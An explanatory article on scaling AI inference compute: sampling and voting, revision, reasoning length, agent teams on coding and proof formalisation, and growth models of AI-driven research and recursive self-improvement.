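An imperfect test limits what extra attempts can achieve. Suppose a model is right 2% of the time, and a test accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Of 10,000 attempts, about 200 correct answers and 490 wrong ones pass, so a passing answer has a 29% chance of being right. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they don't make a passing answer more likely to be right.

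Majority voting doesn't require a way to check answers. It works when the correct answer is the most common one, even if the model gives it well under half the time. A model that is right 30% of the time and scatters its errors widely will almost always be right after enough votes. But if it gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more votes make that answer more likely to win.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), an early study of repeated sampling, documented the gap between coverage and accuracy. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as finding that coverage kept rising with more samples while voting and learned scoring levelled off.

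Choosing better among a model's answers can improve accuracy more than generating more of them. In *Chronos*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). A single answer was right 55% of the time, and a majority vote over 128 answers was right 61% of the time. They then trained a small network to score each answer from how the model's confidence varied over the answer's last 2,048 tokens. A weighted vote among the top-scoring 10% of answers was right 74% of the time, with almost no extra computation.

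### SELF-POT

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, SELF-POT, to measure separately how often models produce a correct answer and how often they submit it. It has 60 competition problems in mathematics, 100 programming problems, 160 workflows in simulated apps and 30 tasks on a computer's command line. Five inexpensive models tried up to four procedures:

- answer once
- write two answers and keep one, by vote in mathematics or by the example tests that come with a programming problem
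- write three answers and then, as a judge, choose one
- write one answer, criticise it and revise it if necessary

The budget is a cap on all the tokens a model writes for a task, including those for judging and criticism. A single answer in mathematics or programming may use up to 131,072 tokens, and a single run at an app or command-line task may use three times as many. The cap doubles for two answers and quadruples for the last two procedures. Models often stop well below the cap, so the procedures' actual costs differed, and Yang and colleagues report each in dollars.

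For procedures that choose among answers, they split the result into two factors:

accuracy = coverage × (chance of submitting a correct answer when there is one)

For revision, let p be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision corrects and d the share of correct answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − p)r − pd

Revision raises accuracy only if the model's initial accuracy p is below r/(r + d), where r is the share of wrong answers it corrects and d is the share of correct answers it spoils. If r is 10% and d is 5%, the threshold is about 67%. A model that starts at 50% gains 2.5 percentage points, while one that starts at 90% loses 3.5.

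The table gives the average change in accuracy compared with answering once, in percentage points.

| Domain | Two attempts | Three attempts and a judge | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| App workflows | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Command line | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

The averages cover different sets of models because only two models had context windows large enough for revision. The small gain from two attempts in mathematics is expected, since two votes either agree or tie, and ties went to the first answer.

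Most of the large loss in programming occurred because the judge often returned no usable choice, which counted as a wrong answer even when a correct program was available. With the original rule, the five models submitted 376 correct programs out of 500. Yang and colleagues then replayed the selection on the saved programs, keeping the first available one whenever the judge failed to choose. This raised the total to 437 and turned the loss of 8.6 points into a gain of 3.6. Replacing the judge with the example tests raised the total to 453, a gain of 6.8 points, and cut the cost by 12–49%. At least one program was correct in 457 cases, so even perfect selection would have gained only 7.6 points.

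Math problems have no example tests, and choosing the right answer was harder to improve there. One model, Qwen3-Next, produced a correct answer to 38 problems but submitted it for only 30, choosing a wrong answer for the other eight. On the same sets of answers, the judge (with the fallback) got 186 of 292 right and a three-way vote got 182, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the app and command-line tasks, an action can permanently change the environment, so the models could not finish several attempts and keep the best. Instead, they drafted several plans and carried out one. Two of the models usually failed before carrying out any plan, so the losses on workflows partly reflect trouble with this procedure. Revision did even worse than drafting several plans. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 78 of the 160 workflows on its own but only 55 when it stopped to review its work after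 every two steps.

Extra attempts rarely let an inexpensive model catch up with a stronger one. Claude Opus 5.5, answering once, solved 57 of the 60 mathematics problems at about 10 cents each. The best result from the inexpensive models was 52, at about 18 cents each. On workflows, Opus scored 148 and the best inexpensive result was 82. The exception was programming, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 of 100 problems in a single attempt at less than half the cost of Opus.

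### Checking each step

Repeating complete attempts is an inefficient way to search when many steps all have to be right. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each of which depends on the one before, and the model guesses each correctly half the time. Without checks along the way, a complete attempt succeeds once in 1,024 tries on average. If the model can check each step before going on, it needs an average of two guesses per step, or 20 in total.

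Checks also make parallel hardware much more useful. Ten processors can guess the first step at the same time, keep a correct guess, and then do the same for each later step. With 100 guesses, they complete all ten steps 99% of the time, compared with 1% if they spend those guesses on ten separate attempts without checking each step. But the search still takes ten rounds, and more processors cannot shorten it, because each guess depends on the result of the previous step.

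*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, groups methods by whether they spend compute on a single line of reasoning, on several complete answers, or on partial answers that are dropped if they look unpromising. The third kind requires some way to judge unfinished work. A single line of reasoning is simpler to run, but the model can recover from an early mistake only by revising what it has already written.

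### One long chain or exponentially many short ones

*Let Me Think!* describes a task in which independent short attempts are a very poor substitute for one long chain of thought. The model receives a list of the connections in two separate mazes, a starting point, and two destinations, and must say which destination is reachable from the start. Each section of a maze has a short path and one twice as long.

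The proof assumes that a model must visit a point to find out where it leads, and that it can visit only points revealed by earlier visits. Suppose the shortest route has 100 steps. A search that can visit somewhat more than 200 points can recover from wrong turns, and will almost always succeed if the maze has many sections. A search limited to somewhat fewer than 150 usually reaches that limit before the end of the route, so it does little better than a coin toss. The number of these shorter searches that a majority vote would need grows exponentially with the number of sections.

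The experiments also used mazes with dead ends. Small transformers trained to write only the shortest route could not tell in advance which path was right. They succeeded about as often as someone turning at random would, which is once in 48 attempts on mazes of depth three and once in 768 at depth five. By the coverage formula, 100 attempts would find the route 88% of the time at depth three but only 12% of the time at depth five. A model trained to write out its whole search, including wrong turns, solved every depth-five maze in one attempt.

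Models can also learn to search for longer without seeing examples of longer searches. One network, which had learned to write routes without any record of backtracking, gave a valid route in 21% of depth-three mazes. After four rounds of training on its own successful answers, it wrote longer chains and succeeded in 92%.

The result covers only independent attempts, so it doesn't show that finding a route is inherently serial. Checking whether two points in a network are connected is in NC, so processors that exchange intermediate results can do it in few rounds. The assumption that points are visited one at a time is also a simplification, based on what seems hard for transformers. *Let Me Think!* also suggests that once a chain is long enough for the task, further attempts can become a better use of compute than a longer chain.

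### Comparisons at equal budgets

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) made one of the first careful comparisons. According to Yang and colleagues, it showed that a small model with well-allocated extra compute could match a much larger one in mathematics, but only on problems the small model already solved some of the time.

Several later experiments favoured longer reasoning. *L1* (2025) found that majority voting was almost always worse than a longer chain of thought with the same total number of tokens, although voting improved some results by more than 10%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long tasks that require many correct steps in sequence. Majority voting with as many tokens as a chain of thought improved results only marginally, far less than the chain of thought did.

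Other studies that Yang and colleagues cite found that, past some length, one chain does worse than several shorter ones with the same total budget. These findings are compatible because extra length helps a lot when a chain is too short to complete the necessary steps, but once the chain is long enough, another attempt helps more.

Ten chains of 10,000 tokens take less computation than one chain of 100,000, even though the total number of tokens is the same. In a standard transformer, each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so later tokens in a chain take more computation. With enough chips to run the ten chains in parallel, they also finish in about a tenth of the time.

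The best systems have kept improving as developers use more compute on each question. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in February that its reasoning system, Gemini Deep Think, scored higher on a test of olympiad-level proofs as compute per question increased, reaching up to 90%. But Aletheia, another of its systems, produced better reasoning with less compute, so the quality of reasoning did not depend on compute alone.

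### Combining attempts over several rounds

Majority voting cannot combine a useful idea from one attempt with a correction from another. In *PaCoRe*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do this. At the highest setting, the model writes 32 independent solutions, and the software keeps only the conclusion of each. The model then reads the 32 conclusions and writes four new solutions. Finally, it reads those four conclusions and writes its answer.

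This takes 37 chains of thought and about 1.8 million tokens per problem, far more than fit in the model's context window. Only three of the chains have to run one after another. If the chains are about equally long, the serial part is roughly 146,000 tokens.

The model scored 94.5% on HMMT 2025. GPT-5, a much stronger model, scored 93.2% using about 16,000 tokens per problem. The table compares Hu and colleagues' model with the one they started from.

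| Method | Tokens per problem | Score on HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, one answer | 48,000 | 75.4% |
| Starting model, vote over 16 answers | 773,000 | 85.9% |
| Starting model, vote over 256 answers | 12.4 million | 84.7% |
| PaCoRe, 4 answers, then a final one | 243,000 | 88.1% |
| PaCoRe, 16 answers, then a final one | 869,000 | 92.9% |
| PaCoRe, 32 answers, then 4, then a final one | 1.8 million | 94.5% |

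Some of PaCoRe's advantage over voting comes from its extra training, since the votes were taken from the model before that training. But the trained model does more than pick the most common answer. As training went on, it more often found the right solution after reading only wrong ones, which voting cannot do.

The gains were smaller in other areas. On the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, the score rose from 9.3% to 16.0%, still below GPT-5's 26.0%. Reading more of its own attempts may help a model less when none of them contains a fact it needs.

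Hu and colleagues also compared running chains in parallel with running the same number in sequence, each starting from the previous chain's conclusion. The parallel version used its compute much better. This is weaker evidence against long reasoning than it seems, because each new chain kept only the conclusion of the previous reasoning. The model had also been trained to read 16 to 24 conclusions at a time, never just one.

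### When revision stops exploring

A model that keeps building on its own answers may stop finding new ones. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, tested three methods of repeated revision with three models on three sets of mathematics and game problems. In 53.8% of runs, the answers settled into a group of similar ones within four rounds, and later rounds rarely produced anything outside that group.

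Settling does no harm if the answer is right. But in 15% of cases where two runs on the same problem both settled, one had settled on only wrong answers and the other had not. Rance and colleagues calculate that escaping such dead ends could improve accuracy by at least 5.8 points.

To keep runs from getting stuck, the researchers picked one of three models at random to write each new answer, since one model may not get stuck where another does. This lowered the share of runs that settled early by an average of 21 percentage points compared with using only the strongest model. Revision with the strongest model alone did not consistently find more solutions than independent attempts, but revision with the mixture had 3.3 percentage points higher coverage than the same number of independent attempts.

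Higher coverage again did not raise accuracy by itself, because switching models also led runs away from correct answers. Using the strongest model throughout gave better final answers than a fixed mixture. A schedule that balanced the two improved accuracy by a little over two points on olympiad problems and games. Rance and colleagues did not test the most capable models, which may get stuck less often.

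### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models very easy questions, such as how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, but added irrelevant puzzles or computer code. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little, but when it reasoned at length, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with puzzles and about 80% with code. OpenAI's o3 held steady or improved at higher reasoning settings. Longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests. These models date from 2025 and are no longer current.

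A long answer can also result from a model's difficulty with a question rather than cause it. Gema and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. On questions with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. Accuracy did not fall this way when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarises several studies in which accuracy rises with the length of reasoning and then falls. One explanation is that each step is another chance for error. Models can also switch away from a good approach too soon. In one of the studies, wrong answers were much longer than right ones, and the models switched between ideas far more often in them.

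Researchers can find when a model has reasoned enough to answer by cutting off its chain of thought at different points and asking for an answer each time. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with six open models in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. On average, 64% of the reasoning came after the point where accuracy was highest, and accuracy at the end was 9 points below that peak, though most of the later steps made no difference to accuracy. The loss was 1.8 points on a set of mathematics problems and 17 on difficult science questions. These figures probably overstate the harm, because the highest of many noisy measurements is partly due to luck.

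*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon et al., 2026) found that stopping at the first correct answer would improve accuracy by nearly 10 points on average in models that reason about images. This measures coverage, since a chain counts as successful if any intermediate answer was right, even by a lucky guess. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most in multiple-choice questions, but models lost a correct answer less often in those (11%) than in free-form questions (24%).

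Finding the best stopping point in these experiments requires the answer key. Without it, a model would have to recognise a correct answer when it reached one, which is the same problem it faces when choosing among independent attempts. Caldarella and colleagues tested practical methods of stopping early, which cut redundant reasoning by up to half but did not prevent models from abandoning correct answers.

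## Teams of AI agents working at once

In an *agent team*, several AI agents take different parts of a task, send one another messages and combine their results. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as searching the web or running a program, reads the result and decides what to do next. Teams differ from independent attempts at a question, which each cover the whole question without benefiting from what the others find.

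A team of agents may finish sooner because its members work on different parts at the same time. It may also solve problems that a single agent can't, because together the agents can hold a project too large for one context window, and one may notice a mistake that another has missed. Both gains depend on communication, which takes time and tokens. Unlike a single agent, which can look back at everything it has done, a team member knows only its own part and whatever the others have told it.

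### Speedups in programming teams

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested whether Amdahl's law applies to teams of AI agents. They gave teams of one to five agents sets of 20 programming subtasks. Each subtask had its own test, and each set made up a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of simulated data or a drawing. In the parallel version of each set, 18 subtasks were independent. In the mixed version, ten formed a chain and ten were independent. In the serial version, 16 depended on one another.

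The researchers took the shareable part of the work to be 90%, 50% and 20% in the three versions. For five agents, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 respectively. When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the measured speedups followed the same order, with almost no gain on the serial version. On the parallel version, teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell clearly short of the limit, while teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not differ significantly from it. The limits are approximate because the shareable part was estimated by counting subtasks, which treats them all as equally long.

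Teams that had to divide the work themselves did much worse. Their median speedup was 0.88, compared with 1.36 for teams with assigned subtasks, so a typical self-organised team took longer than one agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote teammates' finished work, and started subtasks that relied on code not yet written. The median number of failed tests along the way rose from 4 to 19. The one advantage of self-organised teams was that agents could take over work that was waiting for a slow teammate.

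Working faster also took much more computation. On the serial version, teams with assigned subtasks used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent, on average, for a speedup of 1.13. In self-organised teams, token use grew with the number of agents but the speedup did not. A single agent could complete the subtasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether a team can solve harder problems.

### Which tasks gain from a team

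Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured success instead of speed. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and a program simply joins their outputs. In a centralised team, a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another. A hybrid team has a lead agent and some direct discussion between members. Every arrangement had the same total budget of reasoning rounds, so each member of a team had fewer rounds than an agent working alone.

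The table shows how the average score of the best and worst kinds of team differed from that of a single agent, as a percentage of the single agent's score.

| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

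In the financial tasks, a single agent searched the news, then company filings, then other sources, and often ran out of rounds before it had searched widely enough. A team could search them all at once. In Minecraft, by contrast, a single agent could craft a wall in three steps: look up the recipe, move the stone to the crafting grid, and craft. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between them used up rounds.

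Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to lower performance when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This fits the two extremes, since a single agent scored 35% on the financial tasks and 57% on planning. But those tasks also differ in how well they divide into parts, and the other results fit less well. Teams gained little on web research, where a single agent scored 32%, while the best kind of team improved on a single agent's 63% on office tasks. Their full statistical model accounts for about 37% of the variation in scores, although it correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of the task configurations they held back for testing.

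They report that teams failed at only 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of single agents. Their larger figures for error amplification, 17.2 times for independent teams and 4.4 times for centralised teams, estimate how much extra computation coordination failures caused, based on records of the agents' work.

Because the budgets are equal, this is a good test of how to use a fixed amount of compute. It doesn't test what happens when a developer adds agents and pays for the extra compute. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

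### Teams that build web applications

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested that case in October with newer models. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 web applications from written specifications, both as a single agent and as a team, at two levels of reasoning effort. In a team, a lead agent could give parts of the job to up to five other agents at once. An application's score was the share of its tests that passed.

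| Model and reasoning setting | Score, alone → team | Cost per application | Median minutes | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | 77.6% → 84.9% | $1.22 → $3.07 | 12.4 → 11.9 | 1.04 |
| Sol, maximum | 89.0% → 90.4% | $4.82 → $8.54 | 38.4 → 27.6 | 1.39 |
| Opus, medium | 91.5% → 91.2% | $4.08 → $9.10 | 20.3 → 26.6 | 0.76 |
| Opus, maximum | 89.8% → 93.2% | $23.77 → $122 | 74.7 → 174.1 | 0.43 |

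The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents. Only Sol's 7.3-point gain at medium effort was statistically significant, and Vals AI ran each set-up only once.

The two models organised their teams differently. Sol's lead agent divided the application among the others within the first few minutes. Opus's lead usually began by writing out how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in waves. Each wave had to wait for the one before, so the team's work included a long serial chain. In both cases, most of the extra money went on rereading, because each agent has its own copy of the specification and its own working notes, which the model has to process again at every call.

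Reasoning for longer raised Sol's score without a team to 89%, higher than its team scored at medium effort. But it cost 1.6 times as much as that team and took three times as long, so a buyer in a hurry might prefer the team. Using a better model was a stronger alternative than either. Opus alone at medium effort scored slightly higher than Sol's best team at less than half the price.

### Why copies of one model share mistakes

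Agents built on one model have the same parameters and learned from the same text, so they share any gaps or misconceptions that text left. Models choose their words partly at random, so the copies may reason differently, but mostly in ways that were already likely for that model. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) adds that agents tend to agree with what others tell them, even when it is wrong. One agent's early mistake can then spread through the team.

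A formula from statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose each agent estimates a quantity, and the errors of any two agents have correlation r. Averaging n agents reduces the random error only as much as averaging

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent agents. If r is 0.5, 16 agents are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of agents is worth more than two. If r is 0.1, 16 agents are worth 6.4.

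Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found a similar pattern in teams of small models that voted or debated. The benefit of adding identical agents soon fell towards zero, and two agents with different configurations could match or beat 16 identical ones. They explain this by counting only the agents that contribute independent evidence, so a near-copy of an existing agent doesn't add to the count. If each counted agent has a chance α of revealing something the others missed, K of them leave at most (1 − α)^K of the original uncertainty. With α at 0.3, five such agents leave at most 17%.

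Giving agents different instructions also helps. On a set of school mathematics problems, eight agents with the same assigned persona got 90.5% right by voting, and eight with different personas got 93.7%. When the agents debated by exchanging messages instead of voting, the scores fell to 75.4% with the same persona and 85.7% with different ones.

### When a team solves more than its members

A team can do better if its members don't agree too soon. Lattimer and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the 23 hardest problems from ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions. Independent agents solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and an organisation that worked in phases solved 78%. In the phased organisation, agents first explored alternatives to the "idea basin", the line of reasoning that the model would otherwise settle into. A team then checked each promising answer.

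These percentages correspond to eight, 13 and 18 problems. The difference between eight and 18 is unlikely to be luck, but the one between 13 and 18 could be. All three results are for groups of agents, so they show that organisation matters but not how well one agent would do with the same compute. In a separate test, Lattimer and colleagues arranged the same ten agents either as one group or as several teams. The better arrangement depended on the task and scored up to 13 points higher.

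*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026) compares teams of agents with a single agent given equal compute. The teams learned from a few dozen practice problems how to divide roles and when to share information. They averaged 66.7% on five mathematics and physics benchmarks. Their strongest member, working alone, scored 48.8% in an ordinary attempt and 58.7% when allowed as much compute as the team.

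Working alone, the members solved 59.0% of the problems between them. The team scored higher, so it solved problems that none of its members had solved alone. This is good evidence that communication can do more than help choose among answers. But the advantage varied across benchmarks and was largest where agents could recognise correct reasoning when they saw it. The need to recognise correct reasoning also limits repeated sampling.

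Better organisation can also help a team succeed where it would otherwise fail. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, had two versions of its agent software write the database program SQLite from scratch, using only SQLite's documentation. Both versions had the same models and time limit. With the model Grok 4.5, the new version passed 80% of a hidden set of tests within four hours. The old version had so much trouble that Cursor had to pause it before the end of the second hour.

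### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a team of agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The agents proved that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unbounded speeds in finite time.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on this problem took about 130 billion tokens and 2.7 million messages. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems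 it attempted would cost $15 million at the public prices for GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes work would cost $6.5 million.

If 10,000 agents shared the work evenly, each wrote about 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they must have worked separately most of the time. A single agent writing 200 tokens a second would need about 20 years to produce all 130 billion tokens. The agents completed the proof in under four days, including every step that depended on an earlier discovery, so the search was much more parallel than serial.

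Some of the search was sequential. OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the Euler equations, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to build on. Later it collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others.

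OpenAI does not report what one agent, or a smaller team, would have achieved with the same model. At least three things could explain the success. One is the model itself, which OpenAI described as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" and replaced with a further trained version during the run. Another is the number of attempts, since thousands of agents can make thousands of them and only one has to succeed if a computer can check the solution. The third is that the agents may have needed one another's results. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to give the same number of tokens to agents that could not communicate, and to a single agent or a small team over a longer time.

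Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, were also close to a solution and had already solved another version of the Euler problem. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method, which OpenAI denied. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. This makes it harder to argue that only an enormous team could have found the approach.

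### Teams that formalise long proofs

In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Anthropic reports that they proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems, wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean and used about six billion tokens. At 200 tokens a second, one agent would need almost a year to write that many tokens. If one agent needed the same number of tokens, the team was about 30 times faster, a speedup nearly proportional to its size.

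Agents can work on different parts of a proof in parallel, even though later theorems depend on earlier ones, because an agent needs only a theorem's statement to use it. Another agent can prove that theorem later, or at the same time. The team worked from a shared graph of statements and their dependencies on a platform called Prove2Me. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem was at the top of the graph from the first day. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University whose members helped build the platform, describes the graph as the platform's central idea.

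The agents could start anywhere, unlike processors evaluating a deep circuit, because mathematicians had already worked out most of the intermediate results. The agents still had to write precise statements, and a false one would have wasted the work of every agent that relied on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* says that agents usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones early.

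The graph was essential to the result. In earlier attempts without it, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The successful run changed more than one thing, so it isn't a controlled experiment, but the result fits Mieczkowski and colleagues' finding that teams do better when tasks are assigned to agents rather than negotiated among them.

In October the company Axiom Math announced a larger project, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents began with a plan of the proof. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 715 papers and books among its sources in *The Classification of Finite Simple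 Groups, formalized in Lean*.

These projects show that agent teams can do a huge volume of work with very few errors, provided the work comes with a plan and a reliable check. They are weaker evidence of how difficult a problem such teams can solve. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The classification needed somewhat more invention. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the published one, including one where a problem in a theorem's argument required a different route.

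Agents can divide large software projects in a similar way. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000, and the finished 100,000-line compiler could compile the Linux operating system. As with the formal proofs, no single agent was given the same budget for comparison. One agent with a good record of the project might have taken longer to produce the same program but cost less, since it would not have had to coordinate with others.

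### Intelligence as a property of societies

Some researchers think teams matter for a more fundamental reason than speed. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that intelligence has always grown through social organisation, and that AI will too. They expect AI to grow "like a city" rather than as a single enormous mind.

They argue partly from history, pointing out that intelligence in primates increased with the size of the social group. Language then let people build on knowledge without each having to rediscover it, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do what none of their members could. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding how the whole economy worked, and say the accounting system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

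Evans and colleagues also cite their own experiments on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, in which a single model's chain of thought often read like an argument between several people who question and correct one another. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, the models did better on hard problems. Models also develop this pattern without being shown how when developers reward them only for correct answers. Evans and colleagues conclude that developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents, with defined roles and ways of settling disagreements, as into the agents themselves.

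The experiments inside models support the value of disagreement more than that of adding agents. A model that argues with itself does so in one chain of thought, where each remark can respond to everything before it. It needs no second processor and loses no information in messages between agents. Kim and colleagues' results also show that dividing a task among several agents can make the group worse at it.

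The historical argument may not carry over to copies of one model either. A human society benefits because an extra person usually brings some knowledge or experience that the others lack, whereas an extra copy of a model brings none. Copies can become different, however. *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes agents that bid for the chance to act, earn or lose virtual money according to how much they contribute, and gradually specialise. In several tests, groups of agents with limited abilities did better than a more powerful system working alone. OpenAI likewise gave its groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem and encouraged them to try different approaches before it shared their results.

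## Whether many AI researchers speed up research in proportion

Companies that develop AI can also set teams of agents to work on AI research. If agents could do all of the research, a company could turn extra chips into extra researchers, since another copy of a model needs only hardware. If those researchers found a way to run the model on half as many chips, the company could run twice as many copies on the same hardware. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion is its most extreme form, in which each improvement arrives sooner than the last.

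Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company already delegates a growing share of its development work to AI, though no system can yet design and build its own successor. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts that each leading lab's effective workforce will soon grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands. How quickly AI then improves depends heavily on how much this workforce can achieve together.

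### The growth equation

Most forecasts use a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of technology and I the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = k × I^λ / A^β

where k is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they make progress less than twice as fast, because some of them repeat one another's work or get in one another's way.

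Ten times as many researchers speed up progress by a factor of 10^λ, which is about 5 if λ is 0.7 and 2.5 if λ is 0.4. The shortfall from a proportional speedup grows with the number of researchers. A million times as many would speed up progress about 16,000 times if λ is 0.7 and 250 times if λ is 0.4.

Even with λ below 1, the model can predict very large gains in productivity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies it to the whole economy, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. If research effort grows by 4% a year, roughly its rate since 1930, the model gives productivity growth of 0.75 × 4%/2.4, or 1.25% a year. If AI instead multiplied the effective number of researchers by five every year for a decade, there would be about 10 million times as many at the end. Productivity would rise about 50-fold, which would take more than 300 years at 1.25% a year.

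*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies the same model to AI that improves itself, with A as the quality of AI algorithms. If the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so I is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), and progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

Suppose β is 0.5. Each doubling of algorithm quality then makes further progress 1.41 times as hard. If λ is 0.7, the doubled workforce supplies 1.62 times the effective effort, so the growth rate rises by 15%. If λ is 0.4, the workforce supplies only 1.32 times the effort, and the growth rate falls by 7%.

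Forecasters can estimate the ratio λ/β without knowing either exponent. When both research effort and algorithm quality grow steadily, the ratio equals the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. If algorithms have improved faster than research effort has grown, the model predicts an explosion once AI does all the research. The prediction holds only if λ stays the same when there are far more researchers than ever before.

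The prediction also depends on AI doing all the research. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that the benefit in any field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress. As in Amdahl's law, a small share of work that only people can do may limit the gain from any number of AI researchers.

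### A ceiling on useful researchers

The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks λ is unlikely to stay the same. A factory with twice as many workers and machines can make twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice. But repeating a discovery adds almost nothing, so two research teams achieve more than one only if they do different work and can combine the results. *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts that more agents and compute will lead to more repetition.

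Trammell gives the example of trying to lower the cost of making robots in a factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once and finish sooner. So current tools limit how many engineers the factory can use, but better tools can raise the limit.

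He calls such tools *parallelization technology*, a term that includes software for coordinating agent teams. In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current tools can put to use.

AI research faces this limit in two ways. Each experiment has steps that must run in order, so more chips allow more experiments at once, but only advances such as faster chips can shorten each one. The researchers also have to choose different lines of work, learn from one another's results and combine their work.

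Trying every possible model at once would not avoid these problems. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. Trammell calculates that with today's technology, a device that merely stored them all would be so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

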